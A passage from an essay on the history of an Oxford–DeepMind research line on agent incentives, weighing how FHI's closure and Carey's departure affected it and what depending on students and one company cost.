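Low cost also matters less now that researchers have moved from small grids to tests of language models. MONA, for example, trained a version of Gemini. An academic group could still prove theorems about such systems, but it would struggle to repeat the training without a company's help.

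### Whether there was anything left to protect

FHI's part in the research may have been largely over by the time the institute closed in April 2024. If so, the closure should have made little difference to the papers, and the larger change should have come when Carey left in July 2022. The publication record is mostly consistent with this. No 2024 paper had an FHI author, but two of the 2023 papers did, so FHI's part did not end entirely when Carey left.

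If FHI was contributing little by 2024, the research line's survival after the institute closed is weak evidence that joint authorship protects research.

Carey's departure was a better test, because he had led FHI's safety team and co-written most of the group's papers since its founding. He kept working on incentives, and in 2023 he and Everitt published their paper on human control. Joint authorship looks more useful here, since Carey already had a partner at DeepMind to continue with. But he also had a doctoral thesis to finish on the same subject, so he would probably have continued anyway. The public record does not show whether the partnership or the thesis explains why he did.

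Joint authorship therefore seems to have helped the research continue in Oxford after Carey left FHI, and to have kept DeepMind using Oxford's additions. The evidence that it saved the whole line of research is much weaker.

### What the arrangement cost

Relying on students affected which problems the group chose. In 2021, Carey admitted to Christiano that safety problems had waited because projects "had to fit within people's PhDs", and he expected the same constraint the following year. But he thought that with much of the framework in place, the group could study safety more and find out whether its methods worked on real problems.

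The group did turn to safety, and its papers from 2022 and 2023 include work on path-specific objectives, human control and deception. The delay was therefore fairly short, and the earlier theory helped with the later papers.

Other questions stayed open for longer, and the theory still had no measure of an incentive's strength years after *Agent Incentives* acknowledged the gap. In that time, members twice extended the test for value of information to harder diagrams, once in a conference paper and once in Carey's thesis. A student can expect to finish a proof of this kind, whereas a useful measure of an incentive's strength might take years and need data from deployed systems. DeepMind's salaried researchers had no theses to write, and in 2020 they ran the experiments on reward tampering without an Oxford co-author.

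The other drawback is that the research depends on one company and, to a large extent, one employee. Oxford's philosophy faculty could stop FHI from hiring, and Google DeepMind can reassign its staff, as its safety team did when it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

A few researchers outside DeepMind could carry on parts of the work. Benthall and Lujan have extended the models to economics without a DeepMind co-author, and Ward continued to publish on deception and honesty after he left Imperial. Anyone can use the group's open-source software. But no other institution is known to pay a senior researcher to lead this work. If Everitt left DeepMind or changed subject, the research would be harder to continue than it was when FHI closed.
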